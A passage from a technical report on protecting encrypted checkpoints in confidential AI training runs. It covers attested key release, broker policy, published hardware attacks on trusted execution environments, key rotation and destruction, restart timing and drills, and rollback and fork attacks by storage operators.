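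The checkpoint format described earlier needs a new data key at least every time the run starts. Using a new key for every save adds little overhead and lets the owner give out checkpoints one at a time. A 32-byte key takes up 40 bytes when wrapped with the standard AES method. A 54-day run that saves every half hour would have 2,592 wrapped keys, about 104 KB in total.

It is safer for the broker to keep the run key and unwrap one data key per request than to send the run key to every VM. A compromised VM then exposes only the checkpoints whose keys it has requested, and the broker has a record of each request. The load on the broker is small. ByteDance jobs loaded checkpoints into new arrangements 34,794 times in six months, or about 190 times a day.

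A public run key would let the VMs wrap data keys without contacting the broker. But the storage operator could then generate its own data key, encrypt a fake checkpoint with it and wrap the key correctly, and every tag would verify. The coordinator would therefore also have to sign the manifest.

With AES-GCM, anyone who can decrypt a frame can also produce a valid one. An evaluation job that receives a checkpoint's data key can therefore alter the checkpoint if it can write to storage. To prevent this, the manifest can include a SHA-256 hash of each shard and a signature from a key that only the training VMs hold.

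### How the broker releases a key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a sequence for finished models. The model's provider encrypts it and writes a release policy. The cluster then starts a measured confidential VM, which answers a fresh challenge with evidence about its CPU, GPU, operating system and workload. Adapted to the illustrative run, the sequence is:

1. Each server starts a confidential VM, and the CPU records the VM's measurement.
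2. The VM connects to the broker and checks its identity against a public key stored in the VM's measured image.
3. The VM creates a temporary key pair in private memory and asks for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
4. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the challenge and the temporary public key. Each of the eight GPUs signs its own report on the same challenge.
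5. The broker checks the signatures, the manufacturers' certificates and revocation lists, and every other condition in its policy.
6. The broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and logs the release. Only the VM that holds the matching private key can decrypt it.

Starting the run takes 128 CPU reports and 1,024 GPU reports. Step 2 matters as much as the broker's own checks. Without it, the host could direct the VM to a fake broker that supplies a key the attacker knows, and the run would encrypt its next checkpoint with that key.

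A policy for the illustrative run might look like this:

| Condition | Required value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Server | One of 144 listed machines: 128 plus 16 spares | Requests from machines elsewhere |
| CPU | Intel TDX, approved firmware version or newer, debug mode off | Known flaws, and a host that reads memory through debugging tools |
| GPUs | Eight, with valid NVIDIA reports and confidential mode on | Plaintext on an unprotected GPU |
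| Challenge | Issued in the last 60 seconds and never used before | Replay of an old report |
| Measurement | The approved VM image, including the training program and its command line | A program that exports the weights |
| Revocation | No revoked certificate, on a list fetched in the last hour | Use of chips with known compromises |
| Training role | Create data keys and read this run's checkpoints, for at most 128 VMs at once | An extra machine joining unnoticed |
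| Evaluation role | Read one named checkpoint, under a separate measurement | Access to the whole run through one small job |
| Changes to this policy | Signatures from two of three named organisations | One insider approving a malicious program |

The list of servers helps with a weakness in attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual protocol for encrypted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showing that an attacker could divert a connection so that a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

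The broker is the client in key release, so if its connection is diverted, it could send a data key to the wrong machine. Encrypting the key separately, as in step 6, gives more protection than relying on the connection alone. The flaw arises because the protocol checks which software is running but not which machine it is running on, so the policy should also name the machines.

### Why attesting the whole server is too coarse

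The measurement in an attestation normally covers what was in the VM when it started. On many clusters, most of the software is loaded later. Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running programs on clusters, packages programs in containers, groups containers into pods, and can start new pods on a server, or node, at any time.

Confidential AI, a company that sells confidential cloud services, develops a version of Kubernetes called c8s. In its main mode, c8s runs each node as one confidential VM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the node's measurement includes the Kubernetes agent that starts containers but not the containers themselves, so two pods on one node produce the same attestation. If a broker checked only this attestation, any pod could obtain any other pod's secrets. On the illustrative run's servers, a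 log-forwarding tool could then request the checkpoint keys.

The broker can't ask Kubernetes which pod is calling, because the cluster's operator controls Kubernetes and could lie. Confidential AI's *c8s* (2026), the documentation for the August version, describes this solution:

1. The owner writes an allowlist. Each entry names a workload, the hashes of its container images, the command lines they may run with and the secrets the workload may receive.
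2. Software inside the node's trust boundary blocks containers that are not on the list, and keeps an inventory of those it has admitted.
3. When a pod requests a secret, the broker checks the pod's running containers against the inventory.
4. The broker releases the secret only if all of them match a single entry that grants access to it.
5. A helper container writes the secret to a volume in memory, which the other containers can read but not change.

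Checking the command line matters for training because the same container image can usually train a model, evaluate it or export its weights, depending on the arguments. With c8s, a container with the right image but the wrong arguments gets no key. A program that reads its settings from a file needs a further check, because someone could change the file without changing the image or the command line.

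The CPU signs the node's measurement, but the pod's identity still depends on the inventory, which is software running on the node. Confidential AI warns that any process able to take over the inventory's network port could confirm the identity of a pod it doesn't run. In c8s's other mode, each pod is its own confidential VM with its own measurement, but the documentation rates secret release as weaker there because the broker identifies the pod by a label that the untrusted host writes.

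Hardware can also record software that starts later. TDX has runtime registers that a VM can extend with new hashes but not set to a chosen value. One c8s component adds the hash of each container image to such a register, and a broker can then check the signed result. This works only if the component measures every program before that program starts.

For the illustrative run, it is best to avoid sharing. Each VM uses all eight GPUs in its server, so there is little reason to put another workload beside it. The owner can build the training program into the VM image, so that the launch measurement covers it, and run the log tool elsewhere. Every software change then needs a new image and a new policy entry.

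The August version of c8s is not ready for this kind of run. It can verify GPU evidence but doesn't require it before issuing a certificate, and encryption for the fast network links between nodes is still on its roadmap. Its internal network also accepts any machine with a valid attestation until an administrator specifies the expected measurements.

### Requiring every owner to agree

A single broker suits a run with one owner. When several organisations pool their data, each may be unwilling to let another hold the only key. Graphcore's design derives the checkpoint key from secrets that all the owners contribute.

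Suppose three hospitals train a model together. At the start of run Y, each hospital p checks the attestation and sends the security chip a new random secret s_p,Y, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. The chip derives the key for saving checkpoints from all three:

k_save = KDF(s₁,Y, s₂,Y, s₃,Y; "ck")

The label "ck" separates this key from others derived from the same secrets. The key is unpredictable as long as at least one hospital's secret is unpredictable. The chip does not need to keep the key after the run stops.

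Before a new run Z can resume from run Y's checkpoint, each hospital checks a new attestation that gives the restart number and identifies the checkpoint the job will load. A hospital that agrees sends its old secret s_p,Y and a new one, s_p,Z. The chip can then recompute run Y's key. If any hospital refuses, nobody can load the checkpoint. The key doesn't depend on the chip's own secret, so a different chip can take over.

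Because all three hospitals' secrets are required, if one hospital loses its secret, no one can decrypt that run's checkpoints. All three must also respond at every restart. A job that restarts as often as ByteDance's, with 28 runs in 10 days, would need 84 approvals, so each hospital would have to run an automatic broker. A common alternative is secret sharing, which splits one key into three parts so that any two can rebuild it. The run can then continue without one hospital, but any two hospitals can read the checkpoints without the third.

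A less obvious drawback of the published key derivation is that it produces the final model's key, under the label "m", from the same secrets as k_save. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, the chip can send the model's key to the chosen recipients, or the owners can exchange their secrets and compute it. Owners who exchange their secrets can also compute k_save and decrypt every checkpoint from that run. Having the chip send the key avoids this, as would using separate secrets for the two keys.

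### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems has its own policy format. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a proposed standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), for models that run on a customer's servers. A WCM manifest, which is separate from the manifest that lists a checkpoint's shards, identifies a set of weights and the software measurements and hardware evidence a server needs to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it.

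The exchange resembles the sequence above, with a single-use challenge, CPU and GPU evidence, a revocation check, and a key encrypted for the attested program. WCM adds two useful rules. First, the broker must already know which manifest applies, because a requester could otherwise supply its own policy, validly signed by the wrong people. Second, permission expires, and a program that fails to renew it on time must stop serving the model and erase the key.

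OPAQUE's Imran Siddique demonstrates the policy check in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The broker released a placeholder key to a program with an approved measurement and refused to release it to a program with a changed measurement. A public suite of 91 tests also passed, covering signatures, key release, custody while the model is running, and models derived from the original.

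All of this evidence is synthetic. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Pogorelec (2026) explains that the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process. The tests use made-up certificate roots and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU reports. They show that the reference code follows its own rules, but not that real hardware keeps the key secret or that a second company's implementation would agree with OPAQUE's. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. This is stronger evidence, but it still comes from the standard's developer.

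The erasure rule is also hard to verify. Siddique notes that a change of state in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has left memory.

WCM is better suited to the finished model than to checkpoints saved during training. Its manifest describes a particular set of weights, and a run produces a new set every half hour. Two organisations could hardly sign each one by hand. The owner could use a simpler policy for checkpoints, covering the whole run, and use WCM to deliver the finished model.

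### Who controls the broker and its policy

Anyone who controls the broker can decrypt every checkpoint, so the storage operator must not run it. The safest place for the broker is on the owner's premises, with the run key in an HSM. If the owner has no suitable premises, the broker can run in a confidential VM, preferably with a different cloud company.

Like the training servers, a broker in a confidential VM needs its run key back after a failure, and sealing the key to one chip would make the whole run depend on that chip. Instead, the broker can pass the key to an attested replacement while the broker is still running, or recover it from an HSM. In c8s, the broker's certificate-signing key exists only in the broker's memory, and a restart creates a new one. The August version has an optional attested handover, with one active broker at a time.

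The policy needs as much protection as the key. Someone who can add a measurement can approve a program that prints the weights, and the broker will then release the keys as designed. In c8s, only the holder of an operator key can change the allowlist. The broker gets the matching public key at installation. Each signed request expires quickly and covers one exact change, so an attacker can't reuse it for a different change. To revoke an operator key, an administrator has to remove it and reinstall.

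An attacker with one stolen operator key could still approve a malicious program. The two-of-three rule in the example policy prevents this as long as the signers compare the program's source code with its measurement, since a signature on an unexplained hash proves little. Vaswani and colleagues propose that each party compile the reviewed code and confirm that everyone gets the same binary. For a large training program, this requires reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces exactly the same output.

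Administrators should also keep checking the broker after installation. Confidential AI provides a command that compares the broker's measurement and operator keys with the expected ones, and recommends running it continuously. This check protects only those who run it, so the training VMs' own image must include it too.

### When attestation itself fails

All the checks above assume that only a genuine chip can sign a report and that the report is true. Researchers broke both assumptions repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

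In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe a device costing under $1,000 that observes traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. They used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for any program on any machine, even one without a TEE. They could also present another computer's genuine NVIDIA report as their own. Requiring GPU evidence therefore adds little protection once an attacker has a CPU's key.

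In response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said it still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current CPUs.

Physical access can also defeat a chip whose key never leaves it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device made from about $159 of parts that someone can install in minutes and then control through software. On Intel TDX, the device let a malicious VM obtain a valid attestation report with a trusted VM's measurement. In TDX's default mode, it could also switch on debugging for a running VM, letting the host read the VM's memory. The VM's attestation status would not change, so the policy's requirement that debug mode be off would not detect this.

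Two attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, so they fall squarely within the threat model here. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret at the root of attestation on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives a different signing key for each firmware version through a chain of hashes:

seed₂₅₅ = root secret

seedᵥ₋₁ = Hash(seedᵥ)

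Firmware of version v receives a key derived from seedᵥ. It can compute the keys of older versions but not newer ones, so a flaw in old firmware should not endanger updated machines. Someone who has the root secret can compute the whole chain and sign as any version, including future ones, so requiring a minimum firmware version in the policy no longer helps. SEV-SNP can derive its sealing keys from the same secret, so sealed data on such a chip is probably exposed too. A cautious policy would exclude all Milan processors.

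XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes the other software attack, in which a malicious hypervisor can read and modify a SEV-SNP VM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers Mior together with Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these VMs.

During a training run, a single forged report would be enough to make the broker release data keys to an attacker's machine, even if the other 127 servers were sound. The storage operator already has the ciphertext. If the broker had released the run key itself, the attacker could read every checkpoint so far. Having several owners adds no safety if they all trust the same chip maker, since each would check the same forged report and approve it.

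Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only a list of processors that the user knows to be in secure locations. This stops an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought second-hand, but not an operator who tampers with a listed server. A limit of 128 active VMs helps a little, because a forged machine would be the 129th, but the operator could switch off a real VM and take its place. The list also makes recovery harder, because a replacement server can get a key only if the owner has already listed it or approves it quickly.

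The owner of a confidential run still has to trust whoever has physical access to the servers. Protection also depends on contracts, locked racks and inspections, so a data centre the owner has never visited is less secure than its attestation suggests.

### Replacing and destroying keys

When an owner suspects a leak, the usual response is to rotate the keys. Let C be an encrypted checkpoint and W its wrapped data key:

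C = Encrypt(K_data, checkpoint)

W = Wrap(K_run, K_data)

Rotating the run key means unwrapping K_data and wrapping it again under a new run key, which is quick because C doesn't change. For 100 stored checkpoints, the broker rewrites 4 KB of wrapped keys instead of re-encrypting 567 TB.

Rotation doesn't help if K_data has leaked, because the attacker can decrypt C directly without W. Re-encrypting the checkpoint under a new data key protects only the new copy, because the storage operator may have kept the old one. The operator may also have kept W, so replacing a leaked run key doesn't protect earlier checkpoints either.

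| What leaked | Copies the operator already has | Later checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| One data key | That checkpoint is readable for good | Safe, because each has its own data key |
| The run key | Every checkpoint with a saved wrapped key is readable for good | Safe under a new run key |
| A forged machine's access to the broker | Every checkpoint whose key it received is readable for good | Safe once the broker refuses that machine |

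Rotating the run key is still worthwhile before a leak. If the owner changes the key every week and destroys the old one, a thief who later steals the current key can unwrap only the data keys wrapped under it.

Destroying keys is also the only reliable way to delete a checkpoint from storage that an adversary controls. An owner may want to do this when a licence to use some of the data ends, for example. Deleting W has no effect if the operator has copied it, so the owner has to destroy the run key, which would make every other checkpoint unreadable too. To avoid this, the owner first wraps only the data keys of the checkpoints to keep under a new run key, and then destroys the old one. Alternatively, the broker can keep the data keys in its own storage, where all 2,592 would take up about 83 KB, and never put wrapped copies beside the checkpoints.

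In Graphcore's scheme, any one owner can make a run's checkpoints unreadable by erasing its own secret, provided the owners have never exchanged secrets to open the final model. With a broker, the owner has to find and erase every copy of the old run key, including those in HSM backups, and every VM that received a data key has to erase that key from memory.

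## Restarting a run on different machines

When one server in the illustrative run fails, the other 127 stop too, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint. A spare server that has never held any of the run's state has to load 44 GB of it.

Encryption's extra steps take seconds when everything works, but they add ways for a restart to fail. A run can have healthy servers and an intact checkpoint but be unable to decrypt it.

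### From the failure to the next training step

The remaining servers detect the failure when an expected message from the failed server doesn't arrive before a timeout. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on a faster recovery system, gives ten minutes as the default timeout in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues used a 60-second timeout at Meta.

A spare server then replaces the failed one. *BootSeer* (2025), a study of how large training jobs start, divides a start into scheduling, allocating machines, loading the software image, setting up the environment and launching the program. At Meta, allocation alone could take five minutes, and keeping machines on standby removed most of that delay. A confidential run can keep its spare servers booted and attested without giving them any keys.

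NVIDIA's *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements* lists settings that the host checks before a confidential VM starts, such as secure boot and GPU firmware. The host is untrusted, so these checks only catch mistakes early, and the broker relies on the signed CPU and GPU reports instead. In full confidential mode, the GPU driver accepts no work until software in the VM marks the GPU as ready, according to NVIDIA's driver release notes (2025). The example policy allows 128 active VMs, so the broker has to remove the dead server from its list before it admits the spare. The old VM may still be running but unreachable, so the broker should refuse it new keys if it comes back.

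The 127 surviving VMs can keep running and restart only the training program, as long as the GPU driver stays loaded. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) explains that the driver normally shuts down when no program is using the GPU. In confidential mode, this shutdown destroys the keys that protect traffic between the driver and the GPU, and the GPU accepts new keys only after a reset that wipes it. A setting called persistence mode prevents the shutdown.

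Next, the coordinator proposes a checkpoint. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training runs, says the usual choice is the latest checkpoint known to be complete and clean. A manifest helps only with checking completeness. Proving that a checkpoint is the latest requires a record outside the storage system. Numerical errors or silent data corruption caused 37 interruptions in Meta's job with 32,000 GPUs, and a checkpoint saved after such an error still decrypts normally. Engineers may therefore deliberately choose an older one. The coordinator sends the hash of the chosen manifest to every VM so that they all load the same checkpoint.

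The broker releases the data key, and each VM reads its 44 GB, checks the tags and decrypts the frames. If the storage system delivers 200 GB/s in total, this takes

5.67 TB ÷ 200 GB/s ≈ 28 s

Each server receives about 1.6 GB/s, which one core can decrypt.

Some of the data then has to move between servers. Suppose the run trains eight copies of the model in parallel, each spread over 128 GPUs. All 1,024 GPUs divide the 32-bit state among them, but each copy needs a full set of 16-bit weights. If every copy read its own set from storage, the total read would double to 11.34 TB. To avoid this, the VMs can read each weight once and send it to the other seven copies over encrypted connections. Each server then receives another 44 GB from the others.

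The data loaders must restore their positions from the same checkpoint as the weights. If a run reloaded its weights from storage but used a newer position, it would skip the data in between. Meta's system saves positions far more often than weights, but a restarted group of GPUs can use the newer position because it copies its weights from groups that kept training.

Each process also restores the state of its random-number generators. A spare server takes over the failed server's number in the run and loads that server's generator states. If the run continues on fewer servers, the saved states no longer match the processes one to one, so the program needs a rule for deriving new seeds, for example from a secret seed, the training step and the process number.

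Before any process writes a new file, the run raises its restart number and generates a new data key. The broker can issue the number so that no two starts use the same one. The GPUs then reconnect and train the first step.

| Step | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 60 s | Assumes Meta's timeout |
| Attest and admit a running spare | 10 s | Assumption |
| Agree on the checkpoint | 5 s | Assumption |
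| Release the keys | 5 s | Assumption |
| Read, check and decrypt 5.67 TB | 28 s | Calculated from an assumed 200 GB/s |
| Send weights between servers | 9 s | Calculated from an assumed 5 GB/s per server |
| Restore data position and random state, raise restart number | 5 s | Assumption |
| Reconnect the GPUs | 17 s | Meta's measurement on 16,000 GPUs |
| Train the first step | 120 s | Assumption; several minutes at Meta's largest scale |
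| Total | 259 s, or 4.3 minutes | |

A cold spare could add five minutes. The time needed to reconnect is also uncertain, because Meta uses its own version of NCCL, and *FFTrainer* cites 1,000 seconds for 2,048 GPUs. The run must also repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, an average of 15 minutes' worth when checkpoints are saved every half hour.

Measured restart times vary widely. *PHOENIX* (2026) reports a 150-second restart for a job on 64 servers, but its model had only 2.3 billion parameters. On Lablup's 60 servers, loading the checkpoint and training data took a median of 31 minutes. The storage system averaged 151 GB/s during loading, not far below the 200 GB/s assumed here. At 151 GB/s, 31 minutes of loading would deliver about 280 TB, more than 200 times the size of the checkpoint. Servers may have read the same data repeatedly, or the average may not apply to the whole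 period. Either way, the 28-second figure is closer to a lower limit than a forecast. Throughput also fell towards the end of every load, probably because a few processes finished late.

If loading took 31 minutes on the illustrative run, each restart would take about 35 minutes. With one failure every 3.4 days, restarts would take up 0.7% of the run's time, compared with 0.09% if each restart took 4.3 minutes.

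Some systems recover without reading from storage. In the same test, *PHOENIX* replaced the failed server in about 30 seconds without restarting the whole job. Meta's recovering GPUs fetch their state from healthy ones over HTTP. A confidential run would need attested, encrypted connections for these transfers, but the storage operator would have no chance to tamper with the state. This kind of recovery works only if another server holds a copy of the state in memory, so the run still needs stored checkpoints in case of a power cut.

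### When a software update locks the run out

A security patch to the VM image changes its measurement. If the policy lists only the old measurement, the broker refuses to release the key, even though the patched software is safer. The refusal may come days after the update. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so VMs that are already running continue as before. If the operator has patched only the spares, the problem appears when the first server fails and a spare has to replace it.

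Such updates are frequent. Google Cloud's *release notes* record vulnerabilities affecting Intel TDX in February 2026 and AMD SEV-SNP in April. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space release notes* list new images for its confidential container service on May 20 and June 24. At least one update is likely during a 54-day run. Some updates also cannot be reversed. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, servers with Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later cannot return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. A policy that accepted only the exact old firmware version would lock those servers out until the owner changed the policy.

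The broker's log should distinguish a valid report with an unknown measurement, which usually means an update, from a bad signature, which may mean an attack. The owner can avoid locking out updated machines by approving the new measurement in advance and testing the update on one spare machine before updating the rest.

While servers are switching to the patched image, both the old and new images can obtain keys. If the patch fixes a flaw that leaks memory, the host's operator can boot the old image and exploit the flaw. Each old approval therefore needs an end date, and the owner should remove it as soon as the last server has switched. Approving every image that carries the developer's signature would avoid lockouts, but then anyone who obtained the signing key could sign an image that exports the weights, and it would be approved.

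### When the broker or the root key is unavailable

After a power cut, all 128 VMs boot and request keys at once. On Hopper servers that run all eight GPUs in one VM, a simultaneous restart could also happen without a fault. According to NVIDIA's driver release notes, data transfers fail once the CPU-GPU link runs out of nonces, and only restarting the VM gives the link new keys. Servers in a synchronous run transfer similar amounts of data, so they would probably run out at about the same time.

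If the broker is down, the VMs' requests time out instead of being refused. The VMs should wait and retry at random intervals so that they don't overload the broker when it returns. Ending the job and relying on the cluster's scheduler wastes more time. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries came a median of 11 minutes apart, so even a one-minute outage could delay the restart by 11 minutes. The broker can also be running but unable to approve any requests. The example policy requires a revocation list fetched within the last hour, so an outage at a chip maker's certificate service would stop every key release.

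A second broker at another site covers most outages, but it gives attackers a second copy of the run key to target, and the two brokers have to agree on restart numbers and on which VMs are active. Alternatively, VMs can keep the latest data key in memory, so surviving servers can reload the checkpoint without the broker. But the owner then can't cut off a VM immediately, and this doesn't help after a power cut.

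Losing the root key is far worse, because every checkpoint depends on it. The loss may go unnoticed for weeks if the broker has the run key in memory. The run would keep saving checkpoints that nobody could open after the broker's next restart. By the end of a 54-day run, 2,592 checkpoints and 1.3 million GPU-hours of work could be lost. If someone notices while the broker is still running, the broker can wrap the run key under a new root key. If the broker has lost the run key but training continues, the VMs can save a new checkpoint under a new run key.

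The usual safeguard is to split a backup of the root key among several people with secret sharing. Suppose five people each hold a share, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing it and a 10% chance of having it stolen:

| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief can rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |

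A single holder would have a 10% chance of each. In practice the risks are less independent, since five colleagues may work in one building or fall for the same phishing message. Backup shares also bypass attestation, so three holders working with the storage operator could decrypt the model on an ordinary laptop. The holders should therefore belong to different organisations and, in an emergency, send their shares only to an attested broker.

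### Damaged and missing shards

Storage faults are common enough to plan for even without an attacker. Errors reading or writing checkpoints account for 5.7% of ByteDance's faults, according to the company's own classification, which Lablup reproduces.

A single flipped bit makes one frame's tag fail, and the loader must reject the whole 1 MiB frame. In an unencrypted checkpoint, the same flip would change one number and might go unnoticed. The loader should read a rejected frame again in case the network caused the error. If every frame fails, a wrong key or restart number is a more likely cause than damage.

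A run shouldn't replace damaged checkpoint data with zeros and continue, because an attacker could then choose which parts of the model to erase. It could recompute damaged 16-bit weights from the 32-bit copy, but there is no second copy of the optimizer's momentum or variance.

A parity file is a cheaper safeguard than a full second copy. Each server XORs the ciphertext of its eight shards:

P = C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ … ⊕ C₈

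If one shard is damaged or missing, the loader can rebuild it from the other seven and P. The rebuilt frames include their original tags, so the loader can check the result. P is computed from ciphertext alone, so the operator learns nothing new from it. Parity adds 709 GB to each checkpoint, or 12.5%, and rebuilding one shard requires reading 44 GB. The parity files protect against accidents but not against an operator who damages two shards from the same server.

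A shard is missing if the manifest lists its file but the storage system can't find it. The storage system may have falsely confirmed the write, or a cleanup script may have deleted the file. Random file names make accidental deletion easier because nobody can tell from a name whether a checkpoint still needs the file, so only a program that can decrypt the manifests should delete shards. Before loading, the coordinator should check that all 1,024 files exist and have the right length, so that it finds missing or incomplete files before the servers have read terabytes. This check doesn't detect damage inside the files. Reading every file back after each save would, but it adds 5.67 TB of reads every half hour.

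If a repair fails, the run can load the previous checkpoint and repeat another half hour of training, which uses 512 GPU-hours. An operator could exploit this to push the run back as far as it liked by damaging one frame in every new checkpoint. The run should fall back by one checkpoint automatically and require a person's approval to go back further.

### Why saving whole GPU processes is no substitute

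A more general approach saves the entire running program, so the training code needs no checkpoint functions. On Linux, the open-source tool CRIU writes a process's memory and open files to disk and can recreate the process later. For programs that use a GPU, NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint blocks new GPU commands, waits for current work to finish, copies GPU memory to host memory and releases the GPU. CRIU then saves the process. *CRIUgpu* (2025) combines the two tools in one mechanism and reports that it works on large language models.

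cuda-checkpoint doesn't work in confidential mode. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a user reported that it failed with the error "operation not supported". NVIDIA's staff agreed that it appeared to be unsupported and treated the question as a feature request. They also confirmed that live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, was unsupported, because a malicious operator could use it to move a customer's data to their own machine.

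The thread is undated, and NVIDIA's later documents don't make clear whether the restriction still applies. The *Secure AI Operations Guide* doesn't list checkpointing as unsupported, but it doesn't say that it is supported either. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container design list the supported GPUs and software versions but don't mention process checkpoints or migration. An owner should assume that the restriction still applies unless a test on the actual driver shows otherwise.

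Live migration is further along for confidential VMs without GPUs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examines a version of Intel's software in which the source and destination machines use attestation reports to establish trust. In April 2026, Google Cloud made live migration generally available for confidential VMs that use the older AMD SEV technology on its C3D machines. Migration can help with planned maintenance but not with recovery from a crash, because it requires a running VM.

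Even with NVIDIA's support, process images would be a poor choice for a confidential run. A saved process contains its encryption keys and nonce counters, so restoring it twice could make two processes encrypt different data with the same keys and nonces. The images are also much larger than checkpoints. With 192 GB of memory per GPU, 1,024 B200s could produce up to 197 TB per save, about 35 times the size of the illustrative checkpoint.

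Work on encrypting such images has focused on containers. *Towards Efficient End-to-End Encryption for Container Checkpointing Systems* (Stoyanov, Reber and colleagues, 2024) describes CRIUsec, which builds encryption into CRIU. CRIUsec encrypts memory pages with AES-XTS and computes a keyed hash of each page's address, process and ciphertext. It XORs all the hashes into one value, so a restore can detect a change but not identify the damaged page. On memory-heavy programs, CRIUsec was on average 1.57 times as fast as external encryption tools. The tests used a single machine without confidential-computing hardware, and the largest program had 64 GB of memory.

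CRIUsec also assumes that the container software is trustworthy, and according to its paper, container platforms typically trust the operating system too. On an ordinary server, the host's operator controls both, so the design would fit this threat model only inside a confidential VM. The code went to the CRIU project as a proposal, CRIU's *[RFC] Add support for encrypted images*. In an August talk, Stoyanov (2025) described extending the work to synchronized checkpoints across many containers and servers, mainly for distributed training. In a December talk, Stoyanov (2025) covered compressing memory pages inside CRIU before encryption. Neither talk's summary mentions confidential GPUs.

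### A restart drill

The owner should rehearse a restart before training begins and after any change to the VM image, firmware or release policy. At least one rehearsal needs all 128 servers, because Lablup found a storage bottleneck on 60 servers that had not appeared in tests on two to four. Smaller tests can cover the rest. Meta simulates large jobs on CPUs, and one simulation showed that an early version of its agreement protocol took nine seconds at the scale of 100,000 GPUs. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPUs arrived. The owner could test the broker the same way, using 128 small confidential VMs without GPUs.

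The drill should use a practice model of the same size, with its own run key and policy, so that a mistake can't expose the real model. The time limits in this table are suggestions for the illustrative run, not an industry standard.

| What to break | What to time | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one server during a save | From the failure to the first new training step | The run loads the last complete checkpoint, writes with a new key and restart number, and resumes within 10 minutes |
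| Start a spare with a patched image that nobody has approved | From the refusal to the alert, and from the alert to approval | The spare gets no key until the required organisations sign, and the old image gets none after its end date |
| Stop the broker and reboot all 128 VMs | From the broker's return to the last key release | Every VM gets its key within two minutes, without anyone restarting the job |
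| Erase the practice root key | From the first call to the share holders to a working broker | Three shares open an old checkpoint, and two shares do not |
| Flip one bit in a stored frame | Extra loading time | The log names the shard and frame, and the loader repairs it from parity |
| Delete one shard, then a second from the same server | Time to detect each loss | The run rebuilds the first shard, and after the second falls back by one checkpoint and alerts the owner |

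A run can resume incorrectly. Meta finds faulty hardware with a deterministic training mode, in which repeated runs with the same data and fixed GPU algorithms produce equivalent checkpoints. The drill can do something similar by training 20 steps from a checkpoint without interruption, then repeating them after a restart on a spare. The weights, optimizer state and data positions should match exactly. A restart on 112 servers changes the order in which numbers are added, so in that case the owner can require only identical data and a closely matching training loss.

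Restart times also need to be measured again during a long run. Google Cloud warned in its July 2026 release notes that security updates might lengthen boot times for SEV-SNP VMs until November, so a drill in June could have underestimated how long a cold restart would take in September.

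## Detecting old, copied or mixed checkpoints

A restarting run can check that a checkpoint is complete and unaltered, but not that it is the latest. The storage operator may have kept every checkpoint the run ever wrote and can return any of them. To detect an old checkpoint, the run needs a record that the operator cannot revert to an earlier state.

### Why an old checkpoint passes every check

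Suppose the illustrative run saves at steps 120,000, 120,500 and 121,000, and a power cut then stops all 128 servers. When they restart, the operator hides the two newer checkpoints and returns the one from step 120,000. Its key, nonces, ciphertext and tags all come from the same save, so every tag matches.

A valid tag proves that someone with the key once wrote the file, but not that the file is the latest version. Using a new data key for each checkpoint doesn't fix this, because the operator can return the old wrapped key with the old checkpoint, and the broker may unwrap it because jobs such as evaluation legitimately need old keys. A sealed note on disk naming the latest checkpoint doesn't help either, because the operator can also return an old note.

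If one server fails, the other 127 VMs still hold the hash of the latest manifest in memory and can reject anything older. But an operator who colludes with whoever runs the hosts can restart all 128 VMs at once, erasing the hash from memory. Chu and colleagues call this an offline rollback attack, and the restarted program can't distinguish it from an ordinary crash.

### Rollbacks, forks and mixed shards

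| Attack | What the operator does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns a complete older checkpoint with its own manifest | A trusted record of the latest manifest |
| Fork | Starts two copies of the run from the same checkpoint | A rule that only one copy may continue |
| Mixing | Returns some shards from one step and the rest from another | The manifest, and the checkpoint number in each nonce |

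Mixing is the easiest to prevent, because the checkpoint format described earlier rejects an old shard stored under a new shard's file name. Mixing is still possible with state that a run saves separately, such as the data positions that Meta's system saves more often than checkpoints. In a confidential run, each saved position should include the hash of the manifest it belongs to.

Forks are harder to detect because they don't require old data. Both copies of the training run can load the latest checkpoint, so both would pass a test that checks only freshness.

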